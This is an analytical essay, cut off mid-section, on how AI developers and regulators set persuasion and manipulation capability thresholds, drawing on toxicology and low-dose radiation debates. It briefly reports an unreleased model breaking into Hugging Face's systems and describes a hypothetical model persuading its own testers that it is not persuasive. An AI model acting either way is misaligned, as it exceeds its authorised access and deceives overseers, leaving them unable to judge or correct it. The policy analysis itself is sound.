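# Setting persuasion capability thresholds when harm may have no safe dose

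## What a safe level of persuasion would mean

A capability threshold for persuasion is a level of persuasive ability at which an AI developer commits to act, for instance by adding safeguards to a model or holding it back. Companies that build the most advanced AI models already use such thresholds for other dangers, promising stronger protection once a model has a specified ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Persuasion is harder to fit into this scheme because every chatbot persuades to some degree, a new one may do it slightly better than the last, and it is far from obvious that harm begins at any particular level of ability.

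In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer has finished a new model but not yet released it. In tests, one conversation with the old model moves the average person's agreement with a political statement by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. The new model moves it by 5.5. The developer must decide whether to delay the release, monitor the model more closely, warn a regulator, or do nothing. Doing nothing is easy to defend when the increase is half a point. But the same defense works for the next half point, so a developer who reasons this way at every release can reach 15 points without ever having acted. A threshold at 10 points would prevent this, but the developer would have to explain why it chose 10 rather than some other number.

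A safe level of 10 could mean that conversations below 10 do no harm, or that they do some harm but 10 is still a sensible place to start acting. Radiation protection and toxicology have had to distinguish these two meanings, and their vocabulary helps to do the same for persuasion.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means any communication that changes a person's beliefs or behaviour, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example through deception or the exploitation of biases. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), from a group led from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses the terms similarly. It counts as persuasion both rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, as well as mixtures of the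 two. It excludes coercion, because a person can at least in theory resist persuasion. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, but playing on someone's fears can also be manipulative, even without any false statement.

Definitions of manipulation differ somewhat. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on covertness, since manipulators often hide their aims. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) counts distorting, withholding or structuring information as manipulation when it undermines an informed decision. An open appeal to guilt might count as manipulation under one definition but not another.

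A bigger difficulty is that real conversations mix fair and manipulative persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. If the client then joins a gym, that doesn't show whether the evidence or the shaming persuaded her. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because both fair and manipulative cues may have contributed to the change.

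El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the manipulation itself, which wrongs people by subverting their judgement even when it fails to change their beliefs or behaviour. Outcome harm occurs when a changed belief or behaviour leaves someone worse off. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm too. In their example, good arguments convince a person to give a child a nutritious meal, but the person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

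Whether a safe level of persuasion exists depends largely on which harm one counts. If process harm counts, even one manipulative message does some harm by definition, so no experiment could find a harmless number of them, though other considerations may still outweigh the wrong. Whether outcome harm has a safe level is an open empirical question. From here on, "harm" means outcome harm.

### How a safety framework works

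A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities could cause severe harm and how it will respond when a model has them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the usual sequence. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines the minimum abilities a model would need for each. It calls these critical capability levels (CCLs), and one that is still exploratory concerns harmful manipulation. Before a new model's first release, staff run tests to estimate how close it is to each CCL. They use a slightly lower alert threshold so that they have time to prepare. If the model reaches a CCL, the company adds safeguards, such as monitoring use and protecting the model's files against theft, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the model reaches no CCL, Google deems the risk acceptable without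 that further assessment.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares capability thresholds with two main alternatives for triggering action. A compute threshold depends on how much computing power went into training the model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and size of the harm itself. Aviation regulators limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour in this way, but they have long accident records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. Most developers have chosen capability thresholds as a compromise. The Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after its release, which is a serious limitation for persuasion.

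### Dose, potency and exposure

In toxicology, a dose is an amount of something harmful that enters or interacts with an organism. The glossary of the US National Academies distinguishes the administered dose from the dose that reaches the target organ. Persuasion has a similar gap between the messages a model produces and those a person reads and takes in. The response is the effect that follows, such as a tumour in toxicology or a change of mind in persuasion.

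Potency is the effect of one unit of dose. Regulators express a carcinogen's potency as a slope factor, which the National Academies' *Definitions of Selected Terms* explains as an upper bound on the increase in cancer risk from lifetime exposure, usually per milligram per kilogram of body weight per day. Exposure is how many people receive a dose, how often and for how long. A weak poison in the water supply can kill more people than a strong one that few people encounter.

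For an AI model, potency is how far one conversation moves the average person's views. The usual measure is the percentage-point effect, the average movement on a 0 to 100 agreement scale compared with a control group. This is the closest equivalent to what developers mean by persuasive capability. Exposure is the number and length of the conversations. It depends on factors that capability tests don't measure, such as the model's price, which apps include it, and how much a campaign will pay to put it in front of voters.

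*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same division with terms from political science. A voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Most research on AI persuasion measures acceptance, among participants whom the experimenters have already put in front of the chatbot. Real campaigns spend heavily to get voters to receive their messages.

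If each conversation adds the same amount, the two factors multiply:

total opinion change = potency × number of conversations

Suppose model A shifts people's views by 5 points per conversation and has 20 million political conversations, while model B shifts them by 10 points and has one million. A's total effect is 100 million person-points, and B's is 10 million. A capability threshold of 8 points would block B but allow A, because it limits the effect per conversation and not the number of conversations.

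Google does consider exposure, but only once a model has reached a capability level. When its staff then judge the remaining risk, they may weigh the scope of the deployment. Google reasons that small private releases may be much less dangerous than large public ones. A model just below the manipulation level would not get this assessment for its persuasiveness, even if it had hundreds of millions of users, although Google's ordinary safety practices would still apply.

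The two vocabularies do not match perfectly. Potency and exposure are hard to separate completely because a more engaging model may attract more users and keep them talking for longer. Persuasion is also more varied than a single substance. A five-point shift in opinion scores the same whether it is towards a true belief or a false one, so total opinion change is at best a rough guide to total harm.

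### The candidate curves

A dose-response curve relates how much of something people receive to how much effect it has. *Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation* (Brenner, Doll and colleagues, 2003) sketches five curves that could all fit the same measurements at high doses but differ at low doses, where measurement becomes very difficult. The table gives a simple version of each, with *d* for the dose. The numbers are made up so that every curve predicts 100 extra cases of harm per 100,000 people at a dose of 100.

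| Curve | Extra cases per 100,000 | At dose 100 | At dose 10 | At dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect threshold at 20 | 0 up to 20, then 1.25 × (*d* − 20) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear no-threshold | *d* | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Flatter at low doses | *d*² / 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Steeper at low doses | 10 × √*d* | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| Beneficial at low doses | *d*² / 80 − *d* / 4 | 100 | −1.25 | −0.24 |

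An effect threshold is a level of exposure below which no harm occurs. People might have such a threshold for persuasion and ignore weak attempts. But even if every voter has one, some may already be so close to theirs that the slightest persuasion would take them past it. A population has an effect threshold only if nobody in it is that close.

The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is the assumption that added risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. Total harm then depends only on the total dose, not on how it is divided among people. By the table's figures, a million people who receive one unit each would have ten extra cases in total, the same as a thousand people who receive a thousand units each. If there were an effect threshold at 20 units, the million people would have no extra cases.

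The curve that is flatter at low doses is easy to mistake for a threshold. *Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine* (Jafarian-Dehkordi and Hoeschen, 2025) calls it sub-linear. In the table's version, a tenth of the dose does a hundredth of the harm, so even a small dose does some harm. Radiation models of this type usually include a linear term as well, so that risk is *ad* + *cd*². The squared term shrinks faster as the dose falls, and Brenner and colleagues note that this generally leaves a straight line with a shallower slope. Persuasion would follow such a curve if the effect of a single message faded but repeated messages reinforced each other.

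The opposite, supra-linear curve is steeper at low doses, so the first units do the most damage. Brenner and colleagues show how this could happen with a hypothetical population in which 0.25% of women are extremely sensitive to radiation. A modest dose harms nearly all of that group, and after that harm rises more slowly because everyone else is less sensitive. A small minority of very persuadable people would give a persuasion curve the same shape. If this is the true shape, a straight line drawn down from high doses underestimates the harm at low ones, so LNT is not the most pessimistic assumption.

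The last possibility is hormesis, in which a low dose helps and a high dose harms. A little exposure to slick arguments might teach people to see through them. Hormesis is distinct from persuasion that helps people at any dose, as in the coaching and weight-management services that El-Sayed and colleagues mention, whose customers ask to be persuaded.

The choice of curve matters most when doses are small and the population is huge, as is usual for a popular chatbot. Brenner and colleagues warn that a very small radiation risk can become a significant public health problem when it applies to many people. Akbulut and colleagues raise the same possibility for manipulation, where slight harm to individuals may amount to large harm to a society.

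### A fact and a choice

An effect threshold is a level below which persuasion causes no harm. It may not exist, and if it does, researchers would have to discover it and might fail. A trigger level is the level at which a rule requires action. People choose it, so it need not match an effect threshold, and a rule can have a trigger level even if no effect threshold exists.

If no level of persuasion capability is free of harm, a threshold for it would work like a speed limit. The risk of driving grows from walking pace upwards, with no speed at which the danger starts. A town that sets its limit at 50 kilometres an hour has weighed deaths against travel time and picked a round number that drivers can remember and police can enforce. The limit doesn't imply that lower speeds are safe, so deaths at 45 don't refute it.

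A trigger level needs a purpose. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, an article on legal cutoffs, the law professor Kolber (2021) asks readers to imagine a hundred women lined up by height and to mark where "tall" begins. Readers can't sensibly do this until they know what the mark is for, such as reaching a top shelf or playing professional basketball. Similarly, a persuasion threshold of 10 points makes sense only together with what happens at 10 points and what that response is supposed to prevent.

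Kolber also distinguishes smooth relationships from bumpy ones. In a smooth relationship, a gradual change in the input gradually changes the output, as with the dimmer switch in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber 2016). In a bumpy one, a small change in the input sometimes makes a dramatic difference and sometimes makes none. A capability threshold is bumpy. If it is set at 10 points, the developer does nothing new at 9.9 but must apply a full set of safeguards at 10.1, though the measurement may not be precise enough to tell the two apart. If harm itself grows smoothly, a rule that tightens by degrees would fit it better, and so might a standing duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA, in radiation protection). But a developer can commit to a threshold before the results come in, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that safety decisions become more ad hoc without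 predefined thresholds.

Two mistakes are fairly predictable. One is to conclude that any line is arbitrary because no level is harmless, so a developer might as well not set one. The other is to assume that everything below a trigger level is safe. Official language can encourage this second mistake. The *IRIS Glossary* of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which assesses the health risks of chemicals, defines an acceptable daily intake as an amount a person can take in every day over a long period, usually a lifetime, "without suffering deleterious effects". The word "acceptable" implies a choice about what to tolerate, but the definition presents the absence of harm as a fact.

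Google argues that a model below every capability level poses an acceptable risk because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. That is plausible for a weapon that takes considerable expertise to build. For persuasion, the argument fails if a moderately persuasive model can contribute substantially to severe harm by having a large number of conversations.

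If an effect threshold exists and both models are safely below it, the developer with the extra half point doesn't need to do anything. If harm is proportional to dose, the new model does 10% more harm at the same exposure. The developer could cancel that increase by cutting the number of conversations by about 9%, but a capability threshold doesn't take the number of conversations into account.

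## How AI developers and regulators treat persuasion now

From December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI graded its models on persuasion and promised not to release any that scored too high. It then dropped the category. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later, and the European Union now expects developers of the most advanced models to manage a short list of risks that includes manipulation. Several other large developers have safety frameworks with no threshold for persuasion or manipulation.

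### OpenAI's four levels

In the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI would grade each model from low to critical in every category, before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if all its grades after safeguards were medium or lower, and would stop developing any model that still had a critical grade.

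| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to "a low-quality article" | Such articles are already very common and have little impact |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Significant help to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and typical scams |
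| High | Comparable to "a country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Able to make "almost anyone" act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest" | A powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes so much human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce any content up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost. The levels therefore rested partly on how much persuasive content people would be exposed to. Op-eds do limited damage when someone has to write each one, but arguments of the same quality are more worrying when anyone can generate a million of them.

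The line between medium and high was a trigger level, and OpenAI did not present it as the point where harm begins. It called the impact negligible only at the low level. It compared a medium model to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce that someone could hire for politics, marketing or social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). OpenAI was still willing to release a medium model.

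The two lower levels are fairly easy to test. Researchers can show some people a model's text and others a newspaper op-ed, and compare how much each group's views change. It is much less clear how to test for a country-wide change agent. Such a person's influence comes from followers, reputation and years of work, so there is no single conversation to compare with the model's. OpenAI required the comparison to be empirical but named no unit for it. The problem with the critical level is that it requires persuading almost anyone, so a model that could persuade one person in twenty to do something ruinous would not qualify. OpenAI described its levels in all four categories as speculative.

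Under this policy, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, by a narrow margin, and low in the other three categories (*GPT-4o System Card*, 2024). It later rated o1 and GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion too. No model reached high, so persuasion never held up a release. The scale was also too coarse to register small increases, so a model that shifts people's views by 5 points and one that shifts them by 5.5 would most likely have received the same rating.

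### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, includes persuasion in neither its tracked categories nor its research categories. The tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The research categories are for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the conditions for tracking. Nuclear and radiological threats moved to this second list. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

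OpenAI's main reason was that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria, which start from a definition of severe harm. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It set the threshold this high so that the worst dangers would get attention in proportion to their size.

A tracked risk must also meet five conditions. There must be a plausible path to harm, and that harm must be severe. Tests must be able to measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm. The outcome must be new, in that nobody could have achieved it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that there is no feasible way to repair it.

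OpenAI does not specify which of its conditions persuasion fails to meet. Persuasion may or may not count as novel, since propaganda is old but cheap personal conversations with millions of people are new. Measurement is a more serious obstacle, because tests of how persuasive a model is leave out how much people are exposed to it.

The last condition matters most if persuasion has no safe level. Harm that builds up from many small effects is almost by definition not instantaneous, and at any given moment it may still look repairable. It could qualify only as irremediable, and much of it would already have happened by the time that was clear. The condition therefore tends to exclude gradual harms, however large they eventually become. The definition of severe harm does not itself require the damage to come from a single event.

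OpenAI also argued that other measures suit persuasion better. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids using its products to manipulate political views, and its usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying. Its staff investigate misuse, including covert influence operations. OpenAI considers many of the remaining problems systemic or societal. It cites its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where content came from, and its support for legislation on the same subject in Florida and California.

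One advantage of these measures over a capability threshold is that they apply to weak and strong models alike. But they don't automatically become stricter as models become more persuasive, and OpenAI has not committed to any level at which they would. Records of where content came from also do little to limit persuasion by a chatbot whose users already know they are talking to an AI.

### The objections

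The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raised a detailed objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered persuasion one of the best things in the first version, partly because other developers' frameworks lacked it. He accepts that medium-level persuasion should be handled elsewhere in OpenAI and by society at large, and that it makes sense to leave out harms that people can deal with after they start. But he objects to leaving out the two upper levels. He argues that no response by society could cope with a model that can talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, and that a company should track such a capability long before it arrives.

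Mowshowitz also doubts that harm from persuasion would stay reversible, because people who might have stopped it could be persuaded not to. A sufficiently persuasive model could convince its users, and perhaps the people testing it, that it was not especially persuasive. He thinks this problem starts well below the critical level, but doesn't say where.

The argument about reversibility is strong for a model near the critical level but weaker for one that moves opinions by a few points, because most people who talk to such a model can still notice what is happening and object. But Mowshowitz's case for tracking persuasion early doesn't depend on that argument. OpenAI could have made persuasion a research category without accepting that anyone was close to the upper levels, and he treats its failure to do even that as an aggravating factor.

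He also regretted the loss of the low and medium levels, which OpenAI removed from every category because they had played no part in its operations. Those levels had let outsiders place models on a common scale. He had rated GPT-4 Turbo at about 1.5 for persuasion on a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). If harm grows with every increase in persuasive capability, publishing such scores over time would be useful even when no model crosses a threshold, because they would show how much that capability had risen.

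Fortune (2025) reported that several people praised OpenAI for clearer risk categories, while others criticized the removal of persuasion. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, told the magazine that OpenAI appeared to be shifting its approach.

### Manipulation returns without a threshold

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. In August 2026 it found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises a framework that connects safeguards across training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing document dates to 2023. The changes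 OpenAI has described concern monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security. OpenAI was still grading GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework in September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI now addresses manipulation again, in a separate document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework covers four risks: cyber offense, CBRN, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation" for how OpenAI manages the most serious risks, still does not include manipulation.

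The new document also treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. For each of those, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability with examples, such as a tier 2 cyber model that can automate attacks on reasonably well defended targets. For manipulation, it provides a paragraph instead of tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. It says that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other risks but is still working out how to assess this one. It believes that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing before release.

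That position has some force, because monitoring can show exposure (who is using a model, for what and how often) and no test before release can. But the monitoring OpenAI describes targets misuse, such as a coordinated campaign run through fake accounts. If a new model is half a point more persuasive in millions of ordinary conversations, no one has broken a rule and investigators have nothing to find.

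### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google, by contrast, added a critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, and labeled the level exploratory in version 3.1, from April 2026. Google calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent" and expects that it may change the level substantially.

A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect the change to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Google has to use its own judgement to interpret almost every phrase in this definition.

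"Systematically" presumably means that the effect has to recur across people or conversations, so a lucky success with one gullible user wouldn't count. "Substantially" is less clear, because Google gives no number. It could refer to the change in each person or to the total change across a population. A model that moves people by 5 points might fall short on the first reading, however many people use it, but might qualify on the second. The first reading seems more natural, since the level describes what a model can do, not how many people use it.

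The phrase "identified high stakes contexts" limits the level to areas chosen in advance. The framework does not list them, though Google DeepMind's own manipulation experiments covered public policy, finance and health. The phrase "beliefs and behavior" adds a further condition, because people often change their stated views without changing what they do.

"Severe scale" has no figure attached either, unlike OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But it applies to expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability, so many small harms can add up to a severe total. This part of the definition could therefore cover harm with no safe dose, although a model must also meet the other conditions. A model that did severe total harm by slightly changing a very large number of people would probably not meet the "substantially" condition.

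Under its definition, Google counts harm as additional if it exceeds what would happen in a world without generative AI. Each new model is therefore compared with the same baseline, so a series of half-point increases cannot escape notice merely because each model is close to the one before. Google takes a similar precaution with updates. Staff compare a new version with the last one that had a full assessment, which may be several versions back, so small improvements can add up to trigger a new assessment. Both precautions help to detect when a model reaches the level, but they do not address the harm a model causes below it.

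Google recommends security level 2+ for a model that reaches the manipulation level. This is a step above level 2 on a scale that RAND, an American research institute, devised for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The extra measures guard against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google recommends the same level of security for its CBRN and cyber levels, but for different reasons. It argues that harm from manipulation would unfold more slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse, so security that significantly slowed innovation would not be justified.

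The point about speed is reasonable for theft. If criminals stole a manipulative model, the public would have more time to respond than if the stolen model could help build a biological weapon. But that time helps only if someone is measuring the damage, and people are most likely to miss slow harm made up of many small effects.

### The missing lower level and the comparison with rivals

Version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced tracked capability levels, which sit below the CCLs and cover harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set one for CBRN and another for models that might be able to escape human oversight. It applies safeguards at these levels in proportion to the lower risk. It has not set one for manipulation, but it may add more levels as its analysis develops.

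A tracked level would be well suited to persuasion that does moderate harm to many people. Without one, the only threshold is the critical capability level (CCL), at which Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

When Google judges that remaining risk, it may also consider what other companies have released. If a rival's public model is similarly capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. This makes sense for dangerous information, because a terrorist who can already get it from one chatbot gains little from getting it from another.

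Persuasion works differently, because the harm comes from conversations and a new model can lead to more of them. Suppose five companies release equally persuasive models, and each model has 20 million political conversations that would not otherwise have happened. If each conversation shifts opinion by 5 points, each company adds 100 million person-points of opinion change, for a total of 500 million. Yet each company can conclude that its own release makes little difference because the other four models are available. That conclusion holds only to the extent that users switch between chatbots without talking to them more overall.

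OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a comparable clause with tighter conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. The clause covers only the framework's tracked categories, which no longer include persuasion.

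Google has not so far treated its critical capability level for manipulation as a barrier to release. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels.

### Other developers

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, acknowledged in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that highly persuasive models could be risky, but it made no commitment on persuasion because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI based its five conditions partly on this framework, and according to Mowshowitz, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable began there. The August 2025 framework from Elon Musk's xAI covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

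Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has done more than any of these three. It assesses models in seven areas, including persuasion and manipulation, and sets a yellow line and a higher red line in each. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone and suitable for routine use. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If a model is above the red line, its developer should suspend development or release until the risk is under control.

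In the laboratory's 2025 assessment, no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. But most models were already in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Persuasion was one of the areas where current models had advanced furthest on this scale, and OpenAI had just stopped tracking it.

The results differ partly because the organisations set their thresholds at different levels. A yellow result meant that a model could influence people effectively in experiments, a much lower bar than OpenAI's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two findings are compatible, because models can be quite persuasive without anyone having shown that they cause severe harm. The Shanghai scheme has the intermediate level that Google's lacks for manipulation. But once most models have crossed the yellow line, that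 level no longer separates slightly persuasive models from considerably more persuasive ones. OpenAI's medium grade had the same weakness.

### European law

The EU deals with manipulation in two ways. One is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must assess, the same four as in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

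The Code describes harmful manipulation as the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This comes closer than Google's definition to including exposure, because audience size is part of the description. It covers persuasion as well as deception, although the word "distortion" suggests that it isn't meant to cover fair argument.

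Signatories to the Code must define measurable risk tiers for each of the four named risks, based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be one the model has not reached. The Code therefore pushes developers towards a capability threshold for manipulation, whereas OpenAI doubts that testing before release is the best approach. OpenAI presents its framework as the public summary of what it does under the Code. That summary includes no measurable tier for manipulation, though a fuller document might.

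Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies however capable the model is, but only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must be one they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the system's aim or just its effect. A companion provision bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

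The ban sets its own thresholds with words such as "appreciably" and "significant", but they apply to effects on people, not test scores. The preamble to the Act also mentions harms that may accumulate over time, so regulators could in principle count a series of small injuries. But the ban would not cover most of a popular chatbot's persuasion. A chatbot that gives accurate arguments for one side of a political question is not using a manipulative technique, and an individual user whose view moves by 5 points has no obvious significant harm to report.

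### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Whether this covers persuasion depends on how the law defines catastrophic risk. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework partly in response to the law.

The Act sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

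Harm that accumulates from many small effects does not meet this definition, because it neither comes from a single incident nor arises in any of the listed ways. A huge fraud might qualify, because the Act counts theft by false pretences, but an election influenced by millions of conversations would not. OpenAI nevertheless lists harmful manipulation in the framework it publishes for California. The EU Code requires it to, and its own definition of systemic risk includes the single-incident test but is not limited to it.

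New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so in that respect it left more room for cumulative harm. But the harm had to come either from a CBRN weapon or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Changing someone's mind about a tax or a candidate is not a crime, even if a model does it many times. When the governor signed the Act that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

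## The dispute over low doses of radiation

Most AI safety frameworks have no way to deal with harm that comes in very small amounts, a problem radiation regulators have faced since the 1950s. Everyone receives some radiation, and nobody has been able to measure whether a small extra dose adds a little cancer risk or none. US regulators adopted the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that any dose adds risk in proportion to its size, and scientists have argued about it ever since.

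The gray (Gy) measures the energy radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, and the sievert (Sv) adjusts that figure for how damaging the type of radiation is. For X-rays and gamma rays the two are numerically equal, so one milligray (mGy) is one millisievert (mSv). According to estimates that Brenner and colleagues collected, natural sources give a person about 3 mSv a year, a return flight between New York and London about 0.1 mSv, and an abdominal CT scan about 25 mSv to a child's stomach. "Low dose" usually means below 100 mSv.

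### From fruit flies to cancer

In 1927 the American geneticist Hermann Muller reported that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies. He irradiated flies, bred them, and looked for family lines in which the expected males were missing, a sign that a parent had passed on a lethal mutation. Clarence Oliver, one of his students, then found that the number of such mutations rose in proportion to the dose. The doses were very large by the standards of radiation protection, but Muller believed the proportion held at any dose. In his 1946 Nobel lecture, he said there was no threshold.

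Ten years later, amid public alarm about fallout from nuclear weapons tests, a genetics panel of the US National Academy of Sciences took the same view. It concluded that even small doses to the reproductive organs cause mutations, and that the damage adds up over the years when people have children. The panel recommended that the average person receive no more than 10 roentgens (roughly 100 mSv) from artificial sources before age 30.

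The panel was concerned with inherited damage. Its reasoning was later extended to cancer, on the idea that a tumour can start with a mutation in a single cell of the body. In 1957 the geneticist Edward Lewis argued that leukaemia among bomb survivors and irradiated patients rose in a straight line with dose, and over the next fifteen years expert committees came to use the straight line for cancer generally. Studies of the survivors' children found no clear increase in inherited disease, and cancer is now the main reason for using the model.

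### The formulas

Epidemiologists usually measure added risk against the cancer rate that people would have had anyway. The linear model is:

excess relative risk = *a* × *d*

Here *d* is the dose in gray and *a* is the slope, the fractional increase in the cancer rate per gray. If *a* is 0.5, a dose of 1 Gy raises the rate by 50% and a dose of 0.1 Gy raises it by 5%. The linear-quadratic model adds a second term:

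excess relative risk = *a* × *d* + *c* × *d*²

The new coefficient, *c*, sets the size of the part that grows with the square of the dose. A common explanation is that some damage requires two separate hits close together, and such pairs become much more frequent as the dose rises. According to Brenner and colleagues, upward-bending curves like this describe leukaemia after a sudden exposure well.

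Suppose *a* and *c* are both 0.5. At 1 Gy the excess relative risk is 1, so the cancer rate doubles, and each term supplies half the increase. A straight line from that point down to zero would predict an increase of 1% at 0.01 Gy. The formula gives 0.505%, nearly all of it from the linear term, so at low doses the curve is nearly a straight line with about half the slope of the first.

Radiation protection bodies make roughly this correction. *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), a decision by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts the risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer at about 10% per sievert for a sudden large exposure. It reports that advisory bodies halve this for low doses received slowly, which gives 5% per sievert for the general public. At that rate, 10 mSv gives a person a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal cancer.

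### The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The most important human evidence comes from the Life Span Study, which has followed atomic bomb survivors for decades. Researchers estimated the dose to each survivor's organs and compared their cancer rates with those of people who were far enough away to receive less than 5 mSv. Brenner and colleagues point out that more than half of the exposed survivors, some 26,300 people, received less than 50 mSv, although the study is known as one of high doses.

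Survivors with doses between 5 and 125 mSv (34 mSv on average) had a statistically significant increase in deaths from solid cancers, which are all cancers except those of the blood and related tissues. Neither of the two lowest dose groups in that range showed a significant increase on its own. Doctors may also have biased the data by being more likely to record cancer as the cause of death for someone who had been near the explosion. Data on diagnoses, which are less prone to this bias, show a similar increase at 5 to 100 mSv, but it is barely significant.

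The survivors differ from the people radiation rules usually protect. They received their dose in an instant, whereas a nuclear worker receives it over a career. They also lived through a bombing and its aftermath, so they may have been hardier than average.

The lowest doses with a visible effect are those received by children whose mothers had X-rays during pregnancy. In Britain between 1958 and 1961, a typical dose of 6 mSv to the fetus was associated with 23% higher odds of dying of cancer in childhood (95% confidence interval 4% to 48%). Children and fetuses are probably more sensitive than adults, so we can't infer the adult risk from this result, but it makes a universal threshold of, say, 50 mSv hard to believe.

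### Nuclear workers

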